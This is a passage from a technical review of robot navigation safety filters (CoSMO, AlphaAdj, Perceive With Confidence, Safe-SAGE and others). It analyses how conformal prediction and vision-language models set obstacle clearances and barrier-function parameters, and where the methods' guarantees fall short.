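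The guarantee may also no longer hold if the robot moves to a different building. For example, calibration in offices would not reveal that a model fails to recognise spilled oil in a garage.

Feldman and colleagues tested a similar change by varying which side of a room the quadcopter started from, which affected the obstacles it hit. When the calibration data included both kinds of collision, even at a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target for every mix of starting positions. When the data lacked one kind, the miss rate rose sharply as that kind became more common. The calibration set therefore has to include every kind of hazard, but their proportions don't have to be right.

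If a calibration set includes many buildings, its guarantee still holds only on average over buildings, like CORE's risk limit. Scenes from the same building resemble one another, so 99 scenes from one office are not 99 independent cases. To apply the guarantee to a new building, a designer would have to take one scene from each of 99 buildings, as Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each driving scene. Recalibrating while the robot runs, as CoSMO does, can help when conditions change, but only if the robot receives feedback on its mistakes.

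### Larger margins around detected obstacles

Conformal prediction can also determine how much a filter should enlarge the obstacles it detects. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (Dong, Wu and Fang, 2026) does this in a CBF controller for a simulated wheeled robot. The software fits an ellipsoid around each obstacle's cloud of noisy depth points. In calibration, an obstacle's score is the smallest enlargement that makes its ellipsoid contain all its true points.

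With 5,000 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the factor was 1.346. Each axis is multiplied by the square root of this factor and so grows by 16%, which gives an obstacle with a half-length of 30 cm a margin of about 5 cm. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 96.1% of trials, compared with 90.7% when the ellipsoids kept their original size.

Larger obstacles leave less room to manoeuvre, and several constraints together may rule out every command. A second barrier function therefore keeps the range of permitted commands above a minimum size. Without it, the success rate was 94.6%. Dong and colleagues don't report the number of trials, so it isn't clear whether the small difference between the rates with and without it is more than chance.

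The 95% applies to one obstacle in one measurement, but the robot may face several obstacles and measures them repeatedly as it drives. The theorem also doesn't cover objects the sensor has missed, because an object without points has no ellipsoid to enlarge. The method of Thumm and colleagues has a similar gap, because someone who enters unnoticed has no spheres. They assume that exactly one person is always present, and if the camera doesn't find that person, their software continues with its previous prediction.

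In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) do account for objects that the detector misses entirely, because they calibrate on whole rooms. Their robot uses 3DETR, a neural network that draws boxes around objects. For each of about 400 calibration rooms, they find the smallest margin they can add to every box so that the boxes together cover all the true obstacles from every robot position they sample. If 3DETR misses a chair, the margin must be large enough for the boxes around other objects to cover it.

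They also use the stronger kind of guarantee, with 99% confidence for the particular calibration set. For a 5% limit and 400 rooms, this means using the eleventh-largest margin instead of the twentieth-largest. If new rooms are comparable with the calibration rooms, the enlarged boxes cover every obstacle from every sampled position in at least 95% of them. Any planner that avoids the boxes therefore collides in at most 5% of new rooms, provided that the obstacles don't move and the robot knows its own position.

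Considering all positions solves the problem that Feldman and colleagues had when they added their region as a constraint. Larger boxes send the robot along different paths, where it sees the furniture from new angles, but the calibration already includes those angles. When Dixit and colleagues tested 100 new simulated rooms, a version that averaged over positions exceeded its permitted miss rate at every setting they tried, while the version based on the worst position stayed within it.

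The robot can also shrink the boxes as it moves. If the calibration holds in a room, every enlarged prediction there contains all the obstacles, so the software can clear any spot that at least one prediction marks as free. CORE couldn't safely use this rule, because a single miss by its VLM would erase a hazard it had already detected.

Missed objects can make the margin very large. If 3DETR detects one chair but misses another whose far edge is 2.5 m from the first chair's box, that room needs a margin of 2.5 m, enough to block most of a small office. If it detects nothing in a room that contains a chair, there is no box to enlarge, so no margin is large enough. The required margin can stay finite if such rooms fall within the 5% that the guarantee doesn't cover. If they are more common, the margin becomes infinite and the robot can't move.

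## CoSMO, which plans for every label an object might have

Dixit and colleagues enlarge every obstacle because the detector may have drawn the box around it in the wrong place. But a robot can also locate an obstacle exactly and still mislabel it. If it labels a person under a blanket as part of the sofa, it may pass much too close.

One remedy is to keep several possible labels for each object and plan for the one that needs the most room. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for a wheeled robot with a fixed list of five labels: person, car, truck, tree and free space. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to robots that meet kinds of objects nobody listed in advance.

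### From an image to a clearance

CoSMO builds a top-down map of the surroundings, with cells 10 cm wide. A variant of CLIP, the model that labelled objects for the tabletop robot, turns each patch of the camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. CoSMO uses depth readings to find the cell each patch belongs to, and stores the embedding there instead of a label.

The robot also has a dictionary of labels, each with its own embedding and a required clearance. For every cell that contains an obstacle, the software measures the cosine distance between the cell's embedding and each label's. This distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The cell's set contains every label within a threshold distance Q, and the planner uses the largest clearance required for any label in the set.

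Take a cell that could be a sofa or a person. The distances and clearances here are invented.

| Label | Distance from the cell's embedding | Required clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 0.21 | 0 cm |
| Person | 0.24 | 100 cm |
| Plant | 0.31 | 20 cm |

A robot that uses only the closest label treats the cell as a sofa and may brush against it. With a threshold of 0.25, the set contains both "sofa" and "person", so CoSMO stays a metre away. With a threshold of 0.22, the set contains only "sofa", and CoSMO makes the same mistake as the simpler robot.

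The set can protect the robot even if it lacks the true label. For example, if the cell contains a dog that needs 50 cm of clearance, the label "person" in the set already keeps the robot far enough away.

CoSMO passes its map to a path planner and doesn't use a control barrier function (CBF). The space outside the enlarged obstacles could still serve as the estimated safe set Ŝ of a CBF filter, with h as the distance to the nearest enlarged obstacle. Whether Ŝ lies inside S would then depend on the clearances.

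### Adding a label without a new calibration

Sundarsingh and colleagues use probabilities instead of distances, and a cell's probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a model gives a cell raw weights of 6 for "sofa", 3 for "table" and 1 for "plant", so "sofa" has a probability of 60%. If the calibrated rule keeps every label with a probability of at least 50%, "sofa" is in the set. Now the robot learns the label "person", which gets a weight of 5. The probability of "sofa" falls to 6/15, or 40%, and it drops out of the set, even though the image hasn't changed.

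A cosine distance depends only on the cell and one label, so adding other labels to the dictionary doesn't change the distance to "sofa". When Wang and colleagues expanded the dictionary from one label to four, the coverage of a probability-based method with a fixed threshold fell from 100% to 0%, while CoSMO's stayed at about 90%. A designer could also prevent this drop by recomputing the old probabilities and the threshold after every new label, but distances make this unnecessary.

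If the threshold and the embedding stay the same, a new label can only add to an object's set of possible labels. The planner uses the largest clearance in the set, so learning a label never reduces the room the robot leaves around an object.

### Moving the threshold after each error

Ordinary conformal prediction would set Q once, from examples similar to what the robot will meet. Those examples no longer match when the robot drives from a bedroom into a kitchen, and its own detours also change what it sees. CoSMO therefore uses adaptive conformal inference, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) developed for data that change over time. In the paper's tests on stock prices, a fixed threshold failed for shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, but the adaptive one did not.

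At each step, CoSMO measures the distance between the embedding of each cell within 60 cm of the robot and that cell's true label. The largest of these distances is the score S. If S is at most Q, every nearby cell's set contains its true label. Otherwise, at least one cell's set is missing its true label, and the step counts as an error.

The software chooses Q as a quantile of past scores. At a risk level of 10%, Q is the value that 90% of past scores do not exceed. After each step, the risk level changes by the rule

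α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. An error lowers the risk level by 0.045, which raises Q and enlarges the sets. A step without an error raises it by only 0.005. One error therefore cancels out nine successes, and the level can stay steady only if about one step in ten is an error.

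The step size is ten times the one Gibbs and Candès used. With a larger step, the threshold adapts faster but is less stable. Three errors in a row lower the risk level from 0.1 to −0.035. The paper defines Q as infinite when the level is negative, so every set then contains every label in the dictionary, and each obstacle gets the dictionary's largest clearance. This lasts for seven steps even without further errors.

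Such jumps would be a problem for a CBF filter, like a false hazard that appears close to the robot. If the robot is 30 cm from the sofa when "person" joins the set, it is suddenly 70 cm inside a forbidden region. A planner has the same difficulty because it chooses the robot's next position with the current map, and new images and a new threshold may change the clearances before the robot arrives.

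### Labels that arrive late

The update rule needs the true labels, which the robot doesn't have. CoSMO gets them from what Wang and colleagues call an expert, which may be a person or a larger model in the cloud. At every step, the expert receives information about the robot's surroundings, and it returns the label and clearance of each nearby cell τ steps later.

CoSMO uses the expert's answer to add new labels to the dictionary and update the threshold, but not to correct the cell. If the expert reports that the supposed sofa was a person, the cell keeps its old embedding, and the robot gives the person more room only if "person" is now within the threshold.

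A simpler system would write the expert's labels straight into the map. This might be enough, because feedback reached the real robot within half a second, and furniture rarely moves in that time. Wang and colleagues didn't simulate this simpler system, so their simulations don't show whether CoSMO improves on it.

The delay also changes what counts as an error, because CoSMO compares the old score with the current threshold rather than the one in use when it recorded the score. If the score was 0.25 and the threshold was 0.24 at the time, a nearby set lacked its true label. But if the threshold has since risen to 0.26, CoSMO counts the step as a success.

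El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, instead judge each set as it was issued. With a delay of five steps, the rule then splits into five interleaved sequences, each updated using only its own errors. Their bound on the long-run error rate depends on the delay, and is about five times as wide if each sequence gets a fifth of the updates.

In simulations, they also found that the effect of a delay depends on how long old information stays relevant. This may explain why CoSMO's collision rate stayed between 10.0% and 10.9% for delays from 0 to 100 steps. The tests took place in scanned homes where nothing moves, so information about an object is still relevant 100 steps later. Information about a person could be out of date by then, because the person may have walked across the room.

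### What the bound says

Proposition 1 repeats a result by Gibbs and Candès. After T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ)

where α₁ is the initial risk level. The proof only has to track the risk level. Each error lowers it and each success raises it, so its total change equals γ times the gap between the permitted and the actual number of errors. The level can't drift away either. Once it is negative, the sets contain everything and no error can occur, and once it exceeds 1, the sets are empty and every step is an error. If the level stays bounded, so does the gap, and dividing by T makes the difference shrink.

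This needs no assumption about the images or the model, but it takes many steps to become useful. With CoSMO's settings and an initial level of 0.1, the limit is 19/T. After 100 steps the error rate could be as high as 29%, and it takes 1,900 steps to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target.

Proposition 2 extends the result from the delayed errors to the sets the robot uses now. It assumes that the distribution of scores shifts by at most Δ per step, and that knowing the past errors changes the chance of a new error by at most ε. The long-run average chance of a missing label then differs from α by at most τΔ + ε.

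Theorem 1 connects labels with distances. If all nearby sets contain their true labels with probability at least 1 − α′, and the robot keeps every clearance on its map, then the chance that it is too close to anything at that step is at most α′. Combining these results limits the long-run average chance of an unsafe step to

α + τΔ + 2ε

The limit is the error rate the designer chose, plus the delay times the speed at which the surroundings change, plus twice an allowance for errors that come in runs. For example, with τ = 5, Δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 19%.

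Wang and colleagues don't measure Δ or ε directly. They conclude from tests with different delays that ε has a negligible effect in practice, but the underlying assumption is demanding. A robot that has just mislabelled a person will probably mislabel the same person a step later. If the chance of an error is 10% overall but 60% after another error, ε is at least 0.5 and the limit exceeds 100%.

The proof also treats Q as a function of past errors alone, but Q is a quantile of past scores. Including those scores would fix this step but require a stronger assumption about ε.

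### Unsafe steps and unsafe trips

Even if the limit is exactly 10%, it applies to the average step, not to a whole trip. Two robots that each take 100 unsafe steps over ten 100-step trips both meet the limit. One could take ten unsafe steps on every trip, while the other takes all 100 on a single trip and completes the other nine safely. If each step independently had a 10% chance of being unsafe, only about one 100-step trip in 38,000 would be safe throughout.

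A system could even reach the long-run target without looking at the images, by putting every label into every set for nine steps, emptying all the sets for the tenth, and repeating. Its coverage would be 90%, but the robot would lack semantic protection at every tenth step.

CoSMO uses the images, so it should do much better than this. But any rule that controls the long-run average too tightly has some built-in instability. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) analyse a close variant of the update rule in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. With a constant step size, the threshold moves after every observation, so coverage at any given moment keeps fluctuating even if the data come from a stable source. They prove that a single method can avoid this extra fluctuation if it lets the long-run average approach its target no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of observations. A constant step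 size enforces the faster rate of 1/T.

Sundarsingh and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee because their limit applies to a whole mission. They calibrated by environment, much as Dixit and colleagues calibrated by room. Each environment's score is the largest error in the probability of a true label across all observed cells, moments and possible paths. They approximated this score using ten random paths in each of 50 simulated environments.

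The robot had to stay 4 m from a person, 2 m from a truck, 1 m from a car and 50 cm from a tree. With a 90% target, it completed 59 of 61 test missions (96.7%) without breaking these limits. When it used only the most likely label, it completed 40. In many of the failures, the map labelled a person half hidden by trees as "tree". The calibrated set for those map cells contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot kept 4 m away.

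Two failures in 61 missions are just few enough to show a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. CORE's 30 runs could not show this. The label sets contained every true label in only 55 of the 61 environments. The mission success rate was higher because a set that omits the true label does no harm if the robot never goes near that cell.

CoSMO's proof relies on a stronger assumption, that new environments come from the same source as the 50 used for calibration. When Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the lighting and the number and positions of the trees, the share of fully covered maps fell from 90% to 80%, although the robot still completed 93% of its missions. CoSMO can adapt to such changes as they happen, but only if an expert keeps supplying labels. The proof also assumes a sensor that sees in all directions and never fails to measure an object in range.

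### Hazards that are not in the dictionary

CoSMO's dictionary starts empty, and the guarantee applies only once the dictionary contains the true label of every nearby object. Until then, the robot avoids physical contact using its ordinary obstacle map, but has no basis for giving one obstacle more room than another.

If no known label is close enough to a cell's embedding, the set is empty and CoSMO adds no clearance. An object unlike anything in the dictionary therefore gets the least room. CORE, by contrast, treats any area as unsafe unless its model has marked it safe.

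In an appendix, Wang and colleagues show how to close part of this gap. If the robot gives cells with empty sets the largest clearance that any object could require, the guarantee covers those cells even before anyone has named the object. The designer has to know this maximum in advance. The fix also doesn't cover an unknown object that resembles a known one. If "person" isn't in the dictionary yet and the blanket looks like a sofa, the set contains "sofa", so it isn't empty and the robot doesn't use the maximum clearance.

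The tests used clearances of 0, 20 and 50 cm for empty sets, with delays of 0 and 50 steps. Collision rates ranged from 9.4% to 12.1% and did not fall steadily as the clearance increased. At most 2 of the 31 to 40 collisions in each setting happened before the robot had learned the label. This offers limited reassurance because the expert was the simulator, which labels everything near the robot correctly. With no delay, the dictionary includes a hazard as soon as it comes within 60 cm.

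The guarantee also assumes reliable obstacle detection, because CoSMO only enlarges cells marked as occupied. A puddle is as flat as the floor around it, so depth readings would probably show it as free space. The robot would then drive through it even if "puddle" were in the dictionary with a one-metre clearance.

### When the expert is wrong

Under the bound, a set of labels counts as correct if it contains the expert's label. If the expert also takes the person for a sofa, CoSMO records a success, and its measured coverage stays near 90%. By the union bound, an expert that mislabels something near the robot in 5% of steps would raise a 10% limit to 15%. The guarantee therefore still depends on how often the expert misses hazards.

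A false hazard can last longer than a missed one. CoSMO never removes or changes a dictionary entry, so that learning can't make the robot less careful. If the expert once reports a fire that isn't there and requires 3 m of clearance, "fire" stays in the dictionary, and CoSMO may later include it among the possible labels for any orange cushion.

The expert also has to know how much room each object needs. In the simulations, Wang and colleagues set the clearances themselves: 50 cm for tables, 40 cm for cabinets and chests of drawers, 30 cm for showers, 20 cm for TV monitors, and none for 16 other categories, including sofas. When they made the robot's clearances 10 cm too small, collisions rose only from 10.3% to 11.2%. The tests don't show whether a model would choose sensible clearances on its own, or notice that a bathtub is slippery. The paper's introduction uses people as an example,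 but the simulated hazards don't include them.

### Collisions in simulated homes

The main test used 2,195 episodes in Matterport3D, a set of scanned buildings. The robot had to find a series of objects. Entering a hazard's clearance zone counted as a semantic collision and ended the episode, so a robot could "collide" with a table by passing 40 cm from it. The last two columns are calculated from the other two.

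| System | Semantic collisions | Success | Neither | Collisions per 10 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 25.5% | 11.3% | 63.2% | 22.6 |
| Single best label | 13.1% | 18.4% | 68.5% | 7.1 |
| Largest clearance for every obstacle | 8.9% | 8.7% | 82.4% | 10.2 |
| CoSMO | 9.8% | 13.8% | 76.4% | 7.1 |
| CoSMO, all labels known at the start | 9.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 9.0 |
| CoSMO, GroundingDINO as expert | 10.5% | 16.5% | 73.0% | 6.4 |

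Wang and colleagues emphasise that CoSMO reduces collisions by 61.6% compared with the geometric baseline. Most of that reduction comes from using labels at all, since planning with only the single best label already lowers the collision rate to 13.1%. Planning for the full set of possible labels lowers it by another 3.3 percentage points, or about 72 episodes, which is too many to be chance if the episodes are independent.

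The sets also lower the robot's success rate from 18.4% to 13.8% of episodes, because enlarged furniture blocks narrow passages. CoSMO has as many collisions per success as the robot that uses the single best label, so part of its lower collision rate may come from getting less done. In 330 separate episodes, CoSMO got stuck about 44% of the time.

How much CoSMO lowers the success rate depends on the building. In one open layout, it lowered collisions from 12.5% to 7.5% and success from 14.5% to 14.0%. In a more cramped layout, collisions fell from 26.0% to 23.0% and success from 24.5% to 20.0%.

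CoSMO's advantage over a uniform clearance is clearer. Giving every obstacle the maximum clearance of 50 cm prevents about as many collisions as CoSMO does, but lowers the success rate to 8.7%. Some of CoSMO's successes come from passing close to hazards before they are identified. With all labels available from the start, it succeeds in only 10.4% of episodes.

The collision rate showed no sign of falling as the coverage target rose, though it should fall if calibration prevents collisions. In the smaller set of 330 episodes, the rate was 9.1% with a coverage target of 20%, 9.4% with 40%, 10.0% with 60%, 8.2% with 80% and 10.3% with 90%. These differences are small enough to be noise. The label sets may be helping mainly because they often include some label with a large clearance, whether or not it is the right one.

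The row with GroundingDINO, the detector that AEGIS also uses, is the most realistic. Its collision rate is close to that of CoSMO with a perfect expert. Wang and colleagues write that CoSMO with this detector still outperforms the single best label in the smaller set, but their numbers don't support this, since its collision rate there was 13.0%, compared with 12.4% for the single best label.

### Coverage and collisions on a real robot

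Wang and colleagues also ran 30 trials on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in two indoor scenes. The robot had to find a chair while avoiding objects such as a teddy bear, a comic book and figures of Batman and Iron Man. GroundingDINO served as the expert. The sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time, slightly above the 90% target. But 5 of the 30 trials (16.67%) ended in a semantic collision, and the robot found the chair in only 14.

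The two figures are compatible because coverage is averaged over many observations in a trial, while a single violation is enough to end the trial. If a trial had 100 steps and a label was missing in 9.27% of them, the robot would face about nine such steps per trial, or 278 across all 30 trials. Five collisions would then mean that nearly all the missing labels caused no collision, either because another label in the set required enough clearance or because the robot was heading elsewhere.

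Some of the collisions may not have involved a missing label. The robot can also enter a clearance zone if it overshoots its planned path, fails to detect the obstacle, or is already too close when the map changes. Wang and colleagues don't report the causes. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true collision rate is 6% to 35%.

For comparison, the paper reports that the single best label was correct 58.06% of the time. A set that contained every label would be correct 100% of the time, and the paper doesn't report how large the sets were, so the difference doesn't mean that CoSMO's perception was much better. The paper also doesn't report how often the robot would have collided using only the single best label, so the trials don't show whether the sets made the real robot any safer.

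## Designs that limit what the model can change

In CoSMO, a wrong set of labels changes how close the robot may come to an object. Other designers compute that limit from geometry alone and let the model make only changes that cannot undo collision avoidance. The proof that the robot won't hit a mapped obstacle then doesn't depend on how often the model misses a hazard.

### A number instead of a boundary

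Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Dynamic Control Barrier Function Regulation with Vision-Language Models*, built such a filter, AlphaAdj, for a simulated wheeled robot. For each obstacle, the barrier function is

h = ‖p − c‖² − R²

where p is the robot's position, c is the obstacle's centre, and R is the sum of the two radii and some padding. Chen and Chandra describe the system as using only camera images, but this formula also needs each obstacle's position and size.

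The VLM has no influence on h. It receives a camera image, the robot's speed and the smallest current value of h, and returns a collision risk r between 0 and 1. The software converts r into the constant α in the CBF condition h′ ≥ −αh:

α = α_min + (α_max − α_min)(1 − r)^γ

where γ sets how sharply α falls as the risk rises. A high risk therefore gives a low α and a slower approach. If R is 1 m and the robot's centre is 2 m from the obstacle's, then h is 3, and driving straight at the obstacle at speed v lowers h at a rate of 4v. With α = 0.6 the robot may approach at 45 cm/s, and with α = 0.1 at 7.5 cm/s.

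The VLM can change α at any time without affecting the proof. Let A(t) be the integral of α from the start to time t. The derivative of h·e^A is e^A(h′ + αh), which the CBF condition keeps at zero or above, so h·e^A never drops below its starting value h(0). If α never exceeds a fixed maximum ᾱ, then

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−A(t)) ≥ h(0)e^(−ᾱt) > 0

A wrong risk score changes how fast h may shrink, but h stays positive. Control theorists studied a varying α before anyone used a VLM to adjust it. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes methods that tune α to keep the quadratic program solvable.

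A computer applies the condition in steps of length Δt, so each step guarantees only

h_(k+1) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h_k

This keeps h non-negative if αΔt ≤ 1. With αΔt = 1.5, a single step could take the robot past the safety boundary. AlphaAdj recomputes the command every 0.0167 s, so the condition holds for α up to about 60 per second, roughly a hundred times the largest value in the paper's comparison of fixed settings. The squared distance also curves upward, so a straight step never lowers h by more than the linear condition predicts. The proof therefore still holds with discrete steps if the obstacle is fixed and the robot moves exactly as commanded.

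### Why a high α still caused collisions

The experiments don't match this ideal case. Chen and Chandra tested four obstacle arrangements in each of two environments. With AlphaAdj, the robot reached the goal without a collision in all eight setups, but when α was fixed at its maximum, it collided in six, including at least three where nothing else moved.

The likely reason is that the robot cannot move exactly as commanded. The quadratic program can output a velocity in any direction, but a robot with two driven wheels has to turn before it can move sideways. It also needs time to brake. A robot moving in a straight line at the speed limit v = αh has to decelerate at αv. If it is travelling at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it can follow the limit only if α is 0.5 or less. The proof allows any bounded α, but a real robot needs a bound based on how quickly it can brake and turn.

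AlphaAdj therefore also calculates a cap on α from geometry. The cap falls as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or drives faster, and the filter uses the lower of the cap and the VLM's α. Without the cap, the robot collided in two of the eight setups, so a wrong risk score can cause a collision in practice and the design needs the cap. Chen and Chandra chose the cap's parameters by hand rather than deriving them from the robot's braking distance, so the evidence for the cap comes from tests rather than a proof.

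A permanently low α avoided collisions too, but made the robot take long detours. In one warehouse setup with crossing obstacles, the robot travelled 24 m and ran out of time before reaching the goal. Chen and Chandra ran each setup 25 times but report success as a single yes or no, so the results don't show how reliable each setting is.

### Late answers and the revised version

The robot keeps moving while the VLM computes its answer. In the first version of the paper, a round trip took 0.695 s on average, even after Chen and Chandra had shortened the output and compressed the model. The revised version reports 0.158 s. At the stated top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot would travel 35 cm during the first delay and 8 cm during the second. The real distances may be longer, because the first version's results table shows the robot covering 9.97 m in 8.73 s, more than twice the stated top speed.

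If no new answer arrives within a set time (1.8 s in the revised version), the software discards the old answer and uses a stricter geometric cap. In the first version, the timer starts when an answer arrives, so the image used to produce the answer is older than the timer shows.

This fallback can let the robot approach obstacles faster. Suppose α ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, γ is 1, and the VLM has rated the risk at 0.9 because a child is playing ahead, so the filter uses α = 0.15. If the connection then fails while the robot is driving at full speed far from any obstacle, the cap gives α = 0.3, and the permitted approach speed doubles. Keeping the lower of the old α and the cap would prevent this, but one false alarm could then slow the robot until the connection returned.

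The first version tested only plain cylinders as obstacles, so its tests couldn't show whether the VLM responds to what an object is. In the revised version, the robot kept 0.405 m more clearance from a human than from a benign object. This result is useful, but the proof doesn't guarantee the extra clearance. If the nominal controller keeps steering toward the person, a low α only delays the approach. For example, if the robot moves along a line, h is its distance to the hazard, and α = 0.1, a robot that starts 3 m away can be 1.1 m away after 10 seconds and 2 cm away after 50.

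### Changing the push but not the edge

A related method also keeps the boundary geometric but lets meaning affect the robot's direction as well as its speed. Bahati (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields*, computes h from a map so that h is zero on every obstacle's surface. A separate vector field, v, points away from obstacles and is stronger around risky ones. The filter accepts a command u if v·u ≥ −γh, where γ plays the role of α.

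On an obstacle's surface, h is zero and v equals −bn, where n is a unit vector pointing into the obstacle and b is the strength of v. The condition becomes −b(n·u) ≥ 0, so the robot may not move inward. Any positive b gives the same result, so a wrong risk level cannot allow the robot to enter the obstacle. The proof covers robots that take velocity commands.

In *Safe-SAGE*, Yang, Bena and colleagues (2026) used this method on a four-legged robot. They made b larger for people than for furniture and added a sideways push that determines which side of a person the robot passes on.

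*CRA* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces these fixed classes with a risk score based on an object's motion, height, sharpness and heat. The score can move b only between 0.5 and 1.7. If the software has no usable evidence for a factor, it assigns that factor a risk of 0.25, and four such defaults combine to 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68. A plain static obstacle scored about 0.45 in tests, so an object the software knows nothing about gets a stronger push than an ordinary one. In CoSMO, by contrast, an object unlike anything in the dictionary gets no extra room.

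### Add constraints, never remove them

Some hazards need a boundary of their own, such as the column of air above a laptop. A model can supply one without weakening collision avoidance if the software lets it add constraints but never remove any. Let G be the set of states that geometry allows, and let C₁ to Cₙ be the sets that the model's constraints allow. The estimated safe set is then

Ŝ = G ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

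Every state in Ŝ meets all the constraints, including the geometric ones, so Ŝ lies inside G whatever the model outputs. A robot that never leaves Ŝ therefore never leaves G.

The tabletop filter by Brunke and colleagues has this structure because it adds GPT-4o's constraints to ordinary collision avoidance. Zheng and colleagues follow the same rule when they combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. A LiDAR point that matches no object in the image stays on the map as an obstacle.

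CORE doesn't follow the rule, since its VLM also determines which floor is safe. KNOWS doesn't either, because it removes the object the robot is reaching for from the list of obstacles. A robot that picks things up needs some such exception, because it has to touch its target. The designer can limit the exception to one object at a time, but choosing the wrong object still removes a real constraint.

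### What an omission and a false hazard cost

If the model misses every hazard, Ŝ equals G and the robot is exactly as safe as it would be without the model. It won't run into a person, but it may pass 5 cm away. It will also drive across a wet floor, because a distance sensor doesn't detect a wet floor as an obstacle. This is why the geometry-only filter in CORE's simulations prevented none of the unsafe runs. Under the add-only rule, the risk of collision doesn't depend on the model's miss rate, but the risk of these other accidents still does.

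G can also be wrong. In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, a robot running Safe-SAGE drove into a shallow hole. Their own system avoided the hole after they tilted the LiDAR 17° downward so it could measure the bottom.

A false hazard makes Ŝ smaller, and the rule doesn't limit how much. If the model marks the whole room as dangerous, the robot stops completely. Even if a path remains, the filter may never let the robot take it. Feng and colleagues' tests of a language-conditioned filter had a separate category for runs in which a feasible path existed but the filter kept overriding the controller until time ran out.

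A false hazard that appears around the robot is worse, because it can leave the quadratic program without a solution. In the earlier example with a false hazard ahead of the robot and a person behind it, equal penalties for loosening the two constraints made the robot reverse at 15 cm/s. If the designer lets the program loosen only the constraints from the model, the geometric limit for the person holds and the robot reverses at 5 cm/s.

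That ranks constraints by their source rather than by what they protect. Suppose noise in the LiDAR created the phantom, and the model added the limit behind the robot to give the person more space. The program would enforce the phantom and loosen the person's limit, so the robot would back away from the phantom at 25 cm/s, into the space it was supposed to leave free. The person's body is still a geometric obstacle, so the robot should stop before touching them.

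AlphaAdj avoids this problem in a static scene. A robot that stands still has h′ = 0, which satisfies h′ ≥ −αh for every obstacle and every non-negative α. The VLM can slow the robot down, but it can't make the constraints conflict.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is the usual fallback when the program has no solution or the model's answer is too old. It works well for a slow robot on an empty floor, but not for a drone that needs forward speed to stay in the air, and a robot that stops in a fire exit blocks it.

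Moving hazards complicate stopping even for a slow robot. Suppose a person 2 m away walks toward the robot at 1.4 m/s. If h is the distance between them and α = 0.5, h may shrink by at most 1 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s. If a VLM then recognises the person and lowers α to 0.1, the robot has to back away at 1.2 m/s. The more cautious setting makes the robot retreat faster, and it could hit someone else. Standing still would violate the condition, but it might be safest because a person can easily walk around a stationary robot.

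AlphaAdj doesn't calculate this retreat, because its condition includes only the robot's own motion. In one of its tests, an obstacle moves toward the robot at 0.35 m/s. A robot standing still in the obstacle's path would satisfy the condition at every step until the obstacle hit it.

A designer has to choose a fallback that suits the robot and its surroundings. A warehouse robot might brake gently if a forklift could be behind it, and an arm holding a hot pan might put the pan down before stopping. The robot should be able to carry out the fallback without the model, because the model may be what failed.

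### Semantic risk in a distance field

*Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more influence than AlphaAdj does. One neural network reconstructs the surroundings in 3D from an ordinary video camera, and a second labels each pixel. The software enlarges each obstacle according to its label and then computes h, the distance to the nearest enlarged obstacle. The nearest obstacle's label also sets α.

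People choose the margins and the values of α in advance, so the networks supply only the shapes and the labels. On a small wheeled robot steered by joystick, the filter first intervened at 36 cm from a basketball and 56 cm from a dog. Over 12 runs with each object, the smallest distance averaged 14 cm for the basketball and 41 cm for the dog. The whole system ran ten times a second, much faster than a large VLM could answer.

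The software uses labels to enlarge obstacles, but it also drops any surface whose label isn't on a list of relevant obstacles, which breaks the add-only rule. Some filtering is probably necessary, since the floor is a surface too. But if the network labels a sleeping dog as carpet, the dog disappears from the distance field, and the robot loses both the extra margin around the dog and ordinary collision avoidance with it. Dropping only surfaces at floor height would be safer, because that test doesn't need a label.

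In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared the filter with and without semantic margins on 486 trajectories through scanned rooms. They measured progress as the share of the distance to the goal that the robot covered.

| Risk group | Collisions, no margins | Collisions, with margins | Progress, no margins | Progress, with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (15 cm margin) | 14.6% | 11.6% | 67% | 53% |
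| Middle (5 cm margin) | 24.8% | 22.4% | 78% | 63% |
| Low (no margin) | 26.1% | 26.1% | 65% | 65% |
| All | 21.8% | 20.0% | 70% | 60% |

The margins reduced collisions slightly, but they also reduced progress considerably. They provide little information about semantic hazards because the groups reflect the objects' size rather than how dangerous they are.

The 20% of trajectories that still ended in a collision matter more for the add-only rule. The collision check used the room's true shape, while the filter used a map that the robot was still building. Zhang and colleagues don't separate errors in the map from errors in control. With a single camera, however, G also comes from a neural network, so a guarantee that doesn't depend on learned models requires a sensor that measures distance directly.

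### A check that must approve every motion

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits a language model's control over robot motion. The system controls a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. A vision-language model describes the camera image, and software uses the description to define obstacles and a corridor of safe floor. The language model then picks one of five options, such as proceeding, going around an obstacle or stopping, but it cannot set a speed or a steering angle.

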